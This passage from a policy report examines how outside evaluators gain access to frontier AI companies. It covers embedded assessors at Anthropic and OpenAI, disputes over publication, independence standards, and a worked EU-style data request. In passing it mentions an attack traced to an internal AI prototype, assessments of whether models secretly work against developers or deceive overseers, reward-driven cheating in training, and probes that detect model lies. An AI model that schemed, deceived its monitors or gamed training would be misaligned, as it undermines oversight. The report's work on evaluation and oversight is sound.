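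The lack of recourse did little visible harm in these cases because Anthropic never used its veto and OpenAI kept inviting the investigators back. It would matter more with a company that had something worse to hide, because that company could refuse an inquiry altogether. The LessWrong commenter wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The commenter thought that if companies would not agree to this voluntarily, legislators should consider making such investigations compulsory for serious enough incidents.

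## Evaluators working inside AI companies, and who controls what they publish

The three researchers who studied OpenAI's runaway agents had six days and a list of agreed questions. Less than three weeks after their report appeared, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Both companies have since signed agreements with evaluators. OpenAI's first agreements give less access than its chief executive promised, and both companies bargained hard over what the evaluators could publish.

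### What the company leaders promised

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is generous to the proposal, because bank supervisors work for the state and are not chosen by the bank.

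*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the pledge on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

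The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, is less demanding. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could presumably do without having them work on site.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) shortly before release. But a company's own staff may use a model long before that, and some of the worst risks could arise then. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and evaluators can't learn about these by prompting the model. Apollo Research argues that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging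 Face attack, which began much earlier in development. The main model in that attack was an internal prototype that would never have had a pre-release test.

### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, SecureBio and the non-profit lab Transluce, all of which now work with Anthropic or OpenAI. The signatories set five minimum conditions:

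- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions are limited in time and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
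- The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators get the access of the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including one-to-one conversations with employees. Sensitive data about customers and other third parties are an exception.

These conditions are demanding but leave room for dispute. A company may pay its evaluator, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. It may also cut passages to protect critical intellectual property, but the letter doesn't specify who decides what is critical.

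### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter came out. Under the agreement, Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and can watch models during training, follow decisions about their release, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

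Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic defends this by saying that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation. The company had once proposed a stricter arrangement. According to The Decoder, its policy framework called for large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and for a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient candidate. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, which gives it useful experience of how customers use the models but also an interest in keeping those customers confident.

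METR's arrangement looks more independent. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SecureBio is another evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

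Anthropic's stated reason for this is that it cannot safely publish everything relevant to its safety work, so evaluators should read the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. This is close to the case for giving vetted researchers access to confidential data.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes adds that the company can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. METR had asked for roughly this arrangement after its reviews earlier in the year, when Anthropic could still block publication.

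On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the assessment with Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic had called the speed-up significant but less than twofold. In the unredacted report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

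This is a small correction, since Anthropic's public statement was true, though incomplete. But only someone who had read both versions could have made it, and it concerned a number that mattered a great deal to people worried about AI that builds its own successors. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence for it.

### The dispute over publication

Two days before Anthropic announced METR's access, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. Both companies had promised evaluators editorial freedom only a month earlier.

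The companies feared that published findings might reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators working inside a company might carry them to a rival. One of the people said the parties had discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. METR has since agreed to work with both companies, so any such ban must apply to individuals rather than whole organisations. Observation seems more troubling, because the company would learn which records interested the evaluators, and staff might say less with a colleague in the room.

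A third person, who knew about the labs' past dealings with evaluators, said a harder problem is that an outsider may need information the lab regards as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. One example is the training pressure on a model's written reasoning, which METR asked about in its first review of Anthropic.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some of the evaluators seemed to have moved on, according to one of the sources.

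Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators, because those it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications. But it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) treats this as an admission, which is fair, since a right to approve a report is editorial control even if temporary. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

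Reuters also saw one contract with surprisingly liberal terms. According to Stan's summary, the contract states that the labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is right, some labs had already agreed to give evaluators more freedom to publish than these two were offering.

The sources were anonymous and described bargaining positions, not final terms. In the agreements that followed, the evaluators accepted redactions, but those whose terms are known did not let a company suppress a conclusion simply because the company disliked it.

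### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It calls them assessors and gives each a different task. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who also publishes as thezvi, quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of a single agreement.

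| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some lessons |
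| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways its tests missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general protocols, which cover publication and disclosure periods |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Its own report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models |

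In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards its successes, which can teach it to cheat. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. It also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for a second assessment, which would examine the company's monitoring.

Apollo Research has the largest publicly described team, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it stresses its right to "meta-transparency", which means publicly explaining the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

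The rules on conversations are tighter. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo Research evaluator over lunch that someone switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI has not pre-approved that engineer, the evaluator must inform OpenAI before the two discuss it in substance. Even after an approved conversation, Apollo Research can publish what it heard only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

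The approval rule makes some sense, because lunchtime gossip may be wrong and a formal statement commits the company to what it says. But the rule would also show OpenAI which employees had come forward, and an engineer with something awkward to report would probably consider that before speaking.

Transluce's pilot is shorter, running for six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

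The worst restriction concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one, but cannot publish any results about it. If that model turned out to deceive its overseers, OpenAI's executives would know without the public being told. Transluce's complete findings will also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps somewhat. But outsiders have most reason to ask about internal models after an attack that came mostly from an internal prototype.

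Goodfire's role hardly counts as outside oversight. Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire had declined.

### Does the pilot keep Altman's promise?

Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx thought conversations with employees mattered because "they tell you what you're missing."

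OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

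Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible, the questions are valuable and nobody forced OpenAI to do it. But the pilot does not meet the commitment Altman made in September. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible, and did not mention Altman's commitment. He reads this as a retreat and hopes the pilot will lead to something better.

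That judgement seems fair. No employee sees everything, so "employee-like" access could never have meant unlimited access, but it should let an evaluator talk to colleagues without getting approval for each new person. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and deeper access in early 2027.

Wider access would not guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that results are useful once companies have promised to let evaluators in. Under their agreements with OpenAI, Transluce may study a model and be unable to publish the result, and Apollo Research may learn something from an employee that it cannot share. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model they cannot use,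 so the public will have to judge many of these findings by who produced them.

### How independent are the evaluators?

The Forum has a standard for this, AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The company that provides the system must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators fill in. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters, and Transluce will use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI.

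Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's members are independent. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators. Many of these charities are connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has given heavily to AI safety. Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the organisations Bak-Coleman examines, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a charity in this network. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected those companies.

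People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The result was a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), about the standard's loopholes:

- The checklist asks whether staff work for the AI company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It does not ask about a job they have just left or one they hope to get. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.
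- The ban on financial control covers the company under evaluation but not its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement.
- An evaluator's donors can hold stakes in AI companies that nobody has to disclose.
- The standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report may never be invited back.

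Some of these gaps have already mattered. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist entry on simultaneous employment correctly read "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and its list of disclosures is Bak-Coleman's source for them. The standard's general duty to disclose conflicts probably covers such a case, even though no specific question does. But disclosure doesn't remove the incentive, and a newspaper reader who sees only METR's headline finding won't know about the talks.

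Bak-Coleman expects the reply that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and former employees have sold their shares. But the essays' argument is structural and does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. As in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who saw all the ties would trust the result less.

The essays establish that the ties exist, but not that they have changed a finding. METR publicly concluded that one of Anthropic's reports did not adequately support its conclusion, which a captured evaluator would not usually do. It is also hard to staff an evaluation team with people who understand frontier models and have never worked near a company that builds them. The concern that companies can use future access as leverage is harder to answer, because the Hugging Face investigators admitted that the prospect of future access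 had influenced how they wrote their report. Pooled funding would protect an evaluator's income, but the company could still refuse the evaluator further access.

### Embedded and vetted researchers

An embedded evaluator can see more than a vetted researcher likely would under the DSA. Article 40 gives researchers data and the documents needed to understand the data, but it does not let them question staff, experiment on an unreleased model or watch a training run. Someone who suspects that a company's safety report leaves out an inconvenient test would learn more from a month in METR's position at Anthropic than from most datasets.

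But the company decides who gets that position. The virologists who doubt a claim about known viruses could apply to a Digital Services Coordinator but not to OpenAI's pilot. OpenAI's first assessments would not help them either, because those assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, not biological weapons. SecureBio might study the virologists' question at Anthropic, if both organizations agree. The DSA's conditions would also select different evaluators. Accenture would presumably not qualify as independent of commercial interests, while Transluce, a non-profit lab that takes no fee for the pilot, would have a better chance.

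If a company refuses an embedded evaluator's request, the evaluator has no regulator to appeal to. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but that committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation. If OpenAI ended its pilot, the assessors could complain publicly and perhaps sue over a contract, but no regulator could order the company to let them back in, whereas a coordinator under the Digital Services Act can order a platform to hand over data.

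Amodei has since asked for a law on frontier AI, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for it. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Either kind of law could take the decision to admit evaluators away from the companies, but it would still leave out researchers with questions of their own unless legislators added a way for them to apply.

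The embedded evaluators do not claim to fill that gap. The signatories of the Forum's letter called for embedding to complement "broader forms of access for independent researchers", and Transluce says it will keep supporting efforts to expand access for others.

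## What the cases share, where they differ, and a worked request for AI data

The table compares five existing or proposed arrangements for showing outsiders confidential records, including embedding evaluators in a company and letting researchers apply to an authority. The FRONTIER Act column describes the bill as introduced in July 2026.

| | DSA vetted access | AI Act appointed experts | FRONTIER Act verifiers | One-off reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
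|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets the outsiders? | Coordinator in the platform's home country | European Commission | Under Secretary licenses them; the company hires them | The company | The company |
| Who picks the question? | Researchers, within the DSA's systemic risks | Commission | Mainly Congress, through the statute | Company and reviewers, by agreement | Company and evaluators, by agreement |
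| What can they see? | Data in the reasoned request, and documents that explain them | Potentially everything, including the model's weights | Records and staff, as far as the work reasonably requires | Unredacted reports, selected records or transcripts | "Employee-like" access at Anthropic; selected models and records at OpenAI |
| Where? | Coordinator decides | Through APIs or on the company's systems | Company decides, within limits | OpenAI's offices; Anthropic supplied documents | The company's offices |
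| Who rules on secrecy? | Coordinator, then courts | Commission | Company; Under Secretary if an attorney general asks | The company | The company; Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Who controls publication? | Researchers, who must publish | Commission | Company, which must publish a summary and a redacted report | Reviewers, subject to redactions and, at Anthropic in 2026, an unused veto | Evaluators, subject to redactions; Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models |
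| Time limit | 80 working days for a decision, extendable | Commission sets it | A report at least every six months | None set by law; six days on site at OpenAI, about four to ten weeks for METR's reviews of Anthropic | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Penalty for the company | Up to 6% of worldwide revenue | Fine | Suspension of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | None | None |

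Outsiders with deep access can rarely choose their own questions, and the researchers who can choose had seen no data by mid-September 2026. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar range, with a few embedded evaluators who have significant access at one end and many auditors who have more independence but less access at the other. This pattern probably arises because a company will open more files if it knows who is coming and what they will look for. Eight weeks before it named any outside assessors, OpenAI published four areas for them to examine, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The company also published seven principles for their work, which include time to fix findings before publication.

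Even under the DSA, companies choose most of their own inspectors. Very large services must undergo yearly independent audits, but *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) points out that they select the auditors themselves. Vetted researchers are an exception because the companies do not select them.

A public authority may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, are informally reporting to the White House. All three congressional proposals of late 2026 would put their regulator in the same department. In the EU, Digital Services Coordinators are independent authorities, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates with Washington over trade. If the AI Office decided who could read an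 American company's files, it might face diplomatic pressure.

### A hypothetical request

The following request and its numbers are invented. An American company publishes a biological-risk assessment of its new model. The company reports that the model correctly answered 60% of 200 questions about making a known virus, a score below its danger threshold. It has redacted the questions, the marking rules and the threshold. A biosecurity group at a Dutch university asks for the protocol and the model's mark on each question.

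The marks could change what the score means. The model got 120 questions right and 80 wrong, a score of 60%. Suppose 40 of those 80 were refusals that the company counted as failures. The model then correctly answered 120 of the 160 questions it attempted, or 75%. If the redacted threshold is 70%, the verdict depends on how the company treated refusals. The higher figure isn't necessarily the right one, because the model may have refused the hardest questions. But a reader of the public summary would not know that the verdict depended on this choice.

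Suppose also that legislators have copied Article 40 and its delegated act into EU law on AI models, with as few changes as possible. The group could then follow the DSA's procedure, but most steps would need a different rule.

**Coverage.** The DSA's user threshold would exclude a dangerous model with few users. The new law could instead use the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 40(4) also limits research to the risks listed in the DSA and the measures that reduce them. The equivalent provision in the new law would have to refer to the AI Act's systemic risks and let researchers study whether a company's own assessment was sound.

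Article 6 of the delegated act requires companies to publish a catalogue of their data and update it to reflect their risk assessments and audits. For AI, the rule should require an entry for every test the company relied on when it released the model, and for any relevant test it left out. A very detailed catalogue could be hazardous because attackers could learn from it which steps worry the experts. Recital 7 already says companies should consider confidentiality and security when they publish their catalogues. An entry such as "virus production, 200 questions" would be enough for the group to apply.

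The marks are plainly data. The protocol may not be, because the law leaves "data" undefined, but the group can request it under Article 15(2). That provision makes companies supply the information researchers need to understand the data, and nobody can interpret 200 marks without the questions and the marking rules. Still, a binding article that names protocols, item-level results, transcripts and internal reports would be safer. The group must also show that it needs this level of detail, and the example of the refusals should be enough.

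Article 7 gives the authority 80 working days to decide on the request. Unless it employed virologists, it would have to consult outside experts under Article 14, and that article's independence rules are hard to meet in such a small field. If the authority approves the request, it sets the terms of access under Article 9 and publishes an overview of the request under Article 11. Article 11 needs an exception for any detail that would be dangerous to publish.

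The company has 15 days to object to the request by asking for an amendment. It may truthfully reply that an outside organisation wrote 50 of the questions and kept the answers. Article 40 covers only the company, so the new law would have to cover organisations that hold test material for the company, or require the company to include a right of access in its contracts with them.

The company may also object that some transcripts could help someone make the virus. Neither of the DSA's grounds for amendment mentions danger to the public, so the law needs a third ground. The authority could judge this objection by the test that Article 12(3) sets for objections about security and confidentiality. The company would still have to propose an alternative, as Article 40(6) requires. It might offer the marks for all 200 questions and the text of 180, with a neutral description of the other 20. That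 would be nearly as good as the full set for the group's question about refusals.

**Publication.** After the authority decides and any mediation ends, the group gets access and writes its paper. Under Article 40(8), its commitment to publish is subject only to the privacy rights of the service's users. That rule needs changing too, because publishing a finding about a virus could be dangerous even if it reveals nothing about a user.

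### How long it would take

The table adds up the existing time limits for a group that applied on 18 November 2026. It counts the two 15-day periods as calendar days and assumes the authority never extends its deadline.

| Stage | Limit | Total so far | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority decides | 80 working days | 16 weeks | Mid-March 2027 |
| Company objects | 15 days | 18 weeks | End of March |
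| Authority rules on the objection | 15 days | 20 weeks | Mid-April |
| Mediation, including the time to arrange it | Up to 65 working days | 33 weeks | Mid-July |

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on that same November day. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis counted it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, a company would release about 11 more models in the 20 weeks before the group saw any marks. Few companies will keep this up, and some releases may be variants of one model. Even so, the group would be studying a model that many customers had already stopped using.

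Vetted access at the DSA's speed would be too slow to help anyone decide whether to release a model. But it could show that a company counts refusals as failures, which would be useful to know for as long as the company scored its tests the same way. Old assessments also support new ones, because the EU's Code of Practice lets a company do less outside testing of a model that is similar to one it has already found safe.

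Legislators could also shorten the process. While the Commission was preparing the delegated act, CDT Europe, a digital rights group, suggested a faster track for urgent subjects such as an approaching election. It also wanted platforms to comment before the coordinator decided, but only on limited matters such as whether the data exist and whether the security plan is adequate. In the virus example, the authority would then learn about the missing answers during its review instead of four months later.

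Most of the 80 working days are presumably spent checking the applicants, their universities and their security. Under Article 40(8), these checks count for only one project. With standing accreditation, a laboratory would pass them once, perhaps for two years, and the authority would judge only the research question and the data requested. The Commission's 2024 draft gave coordinators 26 working days for the whole decision, which seems realistic for this smaller task. The group would have an answer in a little over five weeks, or in less than ten weeks if the company objected.

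Accredited laboratories might be cautious because they would want to keep their status, much as the prospect of future access affects evaluators now. But a public authority would decide on renewals, so publishing a paper that annoyed the company would be less risky.

### Hazardous and secret test material

Leaked test content could help an attacker or spoil later tests. Both risks grow with each additional reader, and leaked questions can't be made secret again.

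Much of the danger comes from copies, and researchers can work without taking any. CDT Europe recommended "clean rooms" for sensitive platform data. The virtual kind works like the DSA's secure processing environments. In a physical one, researchers use designated encrypted machines that have no internet connection. CDT Europe also proposed tiers, with the most sensitive data reserved for researchers who can show an equally high level of protection. Applied to the virus request, the tiers might look like this:

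| Material | Who could read it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Marks, refusals and the danger threshold | Every vetted member of the group | Virtual clean room |
| Most questions, marking rules and transcripts | Members with security training | Physical clean room |
| Transcripts with hazardous steps | One or two members with a government security check | Physical clean room, with an official present |

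The group could test its suspicion about refusals with data from the first tier, which would do little harm if leaked. It would need the other tiers only to judge whether the questions were any good.

When a company runs the clean room, it controls what goes in, so CDT Europe wanted independent audits to check that companies were not manipulating the data. It also wanted companies to preserve what they had shown to one team so that another could repeat the work. With AI data, researchers who have thousands of pages of transcripts will want an AI model to help read them, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but an ordinary chatbot would send the text out of the room. The authority would have to supply a model that runs inside the room and ban any other in the reasoned request, since Article 15(3) otherwise prevents companies from limiting standard analytical tools.

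Classification is harder to deal with. If a government agency helped to write the virus test, it might classify some of the questions or results, and then no university group could read them without clearance. The delegated act offers little here beyond the extra time that recital 10 allows. Legislators could at least require that a government, and never the company, decide what to classify. They could also require the company to separate classified passages from the rest, so that one secret question did not block access to the whole file. Cleared officials could then check the secret part and state publicly whether it supported the verdict. The public would have to trust those officials, and the group could not argue with them, but vetted access offers no better option for material that really is classified.

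### Who would qualify

Few people who can test frontier models are free of ties to the industry, and critics object to more than direct payments. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism. If the authority rejected everyone with any connection to the industry or its donors, it might have almost nobody left to approve.

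This objection is weaker for the virus request than for most AI research. The group mainly needs virologists to judge whether 200 questions cover the difficult steps in making a virus, and most virologists have never worked for an AI company. It also needs someone who knows how prompts, tools and repeated attempts affect a model's score, and that person is more likely to have a conflict of interest. The authority could lend the group a neutral adviser from the pool of experts it consults under Article 14.

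Article 8 of the delegated act is also less strict than it may appear, because the declaration of independence covers only commercial interests "relevant to the specific project". An engineer who left an AI company five years ago might pass, but one who holds its shares should not. The law could settle the cases in between with a fixed cooling-off period. OpenAI already has rules on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods for its embedded assessors, so it would have difficulty arguing that the idea is unworkable.

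Somebody would have to pay for the clean room, the adviser and the group's time. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better than its own payments to Accenture. The authority could provide such funding by collecting a levy from the largest developers and distributing it. The money would still come from the industry, but no company could cut off a particular group's funding.

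### Publishing a dangerous finding

Suppose the group finds that the company marked 15 correct answers as wrong, and that one of them contains a shortcut the virologists had not seen before. The public should learn that the true score was 135 out of 200, or 67.5%, because that is close to the threshold, but nobody outside a secure room should learn the shortcut.

These two pieces of information are easy to separate. Researchers can usually report how many answers the company mismarked, how it treated refusals and whether the verdict still holds without repeating what the model wrote. But sometimes the evidence itself is hazardous. If the company insisted that the 15 answers really were wrong, the group could not prove its case in public without publishing the answers.

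A review before publication could cover this. The authority, not the company, would read the draft and remove only what would materially help an attacker or reveal a real trade secret. The authority would have to give written reasons for each cut and meet a short deadline, say 20 working days, after which the group could publish. The group should be free to say that cuts exist and how they affect its argument, as Apollo Research and Transluce can at OpenAI. The company could see the draft at the same time and fix the problem, but a request for more time would not extend the deadline.

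The authority could become a censor, because if it had already accepted the company's assessment, a paper showing that the assessment was wrong would embarrass them both. Someone else should therefore hear appeals. CDT Europe's main proposal for the DSA was an independent advisory body, with its own legal status and budget, that would help with vetting and check that researchers, platforms and coordinators applied the rules consistently. Such a body could review disputed cuts if it had members who could read hazardous material.

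### American companies and European courts

The leading American developers keep most of their records, staff and lawyers in the United States. A company there could tell the Dutch group's authority that US export rules forbid it from showing hazardous technical details to foreigners, or it could refuse and go to court. It could also release its next model everywhere except Europe.

European law can bind foreign companies that want European customers. X is headquartered in the United States, but the Commission fined it and a Berlin court ordered it to give researchers data. If export rules were the real obstacle, the clean room could be in the company's American offices, and the authority could send researchers whom the US government was willing to admit. That would be expensive and would give the US government partial control over which researchers saw the data.

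Delay is the more serious problem. The company could go to court at any stage, and a lawsuit could outlast several generations of models. Legislators could require access to begin while the case continued, but judges would often suspend it, because researchers can't unlearn a secret that the court later decides to protect. Judges might be more willing to allow access in a physical clean room, with publication on hold until they had ruled. The group could then finish its analysis during the case and publish it if it won.

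There is no legal response to political retaliation. The United States has imposed sanctions on some people who worked on enforcing the DSA, and a request for an American company's biological tests would be at least as provocative as a request for public posts. An American law that gave researchers their own route to the data would remove much of the conflict, but none of the bills in Congress includes such a route.

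### Do outsiders need the model as well?

The Dutch group asked for records, not the model itself. A company might instead allow many queries to the model but provide no records. Goyal and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how auditors' resources compare.

Their simulated auditors were small neural networks, which they call probes. They looked for combinations of access, queries and computing power that produced equally good audits. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with deep access and few queries, a company and an auditor can trade depth of access for number of queries.

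They tried this on three tasks. In the table, AUROC is the chance that the auditor ranks a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | What helped most | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and computing power | More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes; more access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
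| Detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals | AUROC of 0.50 from predictions alone, rising to roughly 0.69 on average with every layer visible |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer | AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer |

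The differences make sense. A gap between two groups appears in the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them. In the second task, the dishonest developer picked a similar input that gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The false answer looked plausible, and an auditor with only the predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Access to the layer closest to the input helped noticeably, probably because that layer still carried traces of the input the model had actually received.

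In lie detection, nearly all the benefit came from the first layer the auditor could see, the one closest to the output. It added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. But the probes had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie, told by models instructed to deceive. With all the data and full access, their AUROC averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. On some new kinds of lie, extra access or extra data made the probes worse.

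The value of model access therefore depends on the task, and a law that grants every auditor the same level of access will give some too much and others too little. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. They warn that their curves do not represent all audits, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources. Two of their three tasks used tiny models with five input features.

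None of the tasks involved reading what a company had written about its own tests, so the experiments can't show how many queries would make up for a missing transcript, or whether the Dutch group could do without access to the model. They do support asking what a particular question requires. The group needs the marks and the marking rules to find out whether the company counted refusals as failures, and access to the model's internal layers would not help with that. It would need the model to find out whether the model can now do better than it did in the test.

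Goyal and colleagues reason that a dishonest developer can fake a single output more easily than many consistent layers of internal activity. This reasoning applies only partly to documents. Adjusting one published score should be easier than inventing 200 transcripts, the logs and an internal report that all agree, but a company can edit text more easily than it can forge a network's activity. It can also hand over honest records and leave out the awkward ones.

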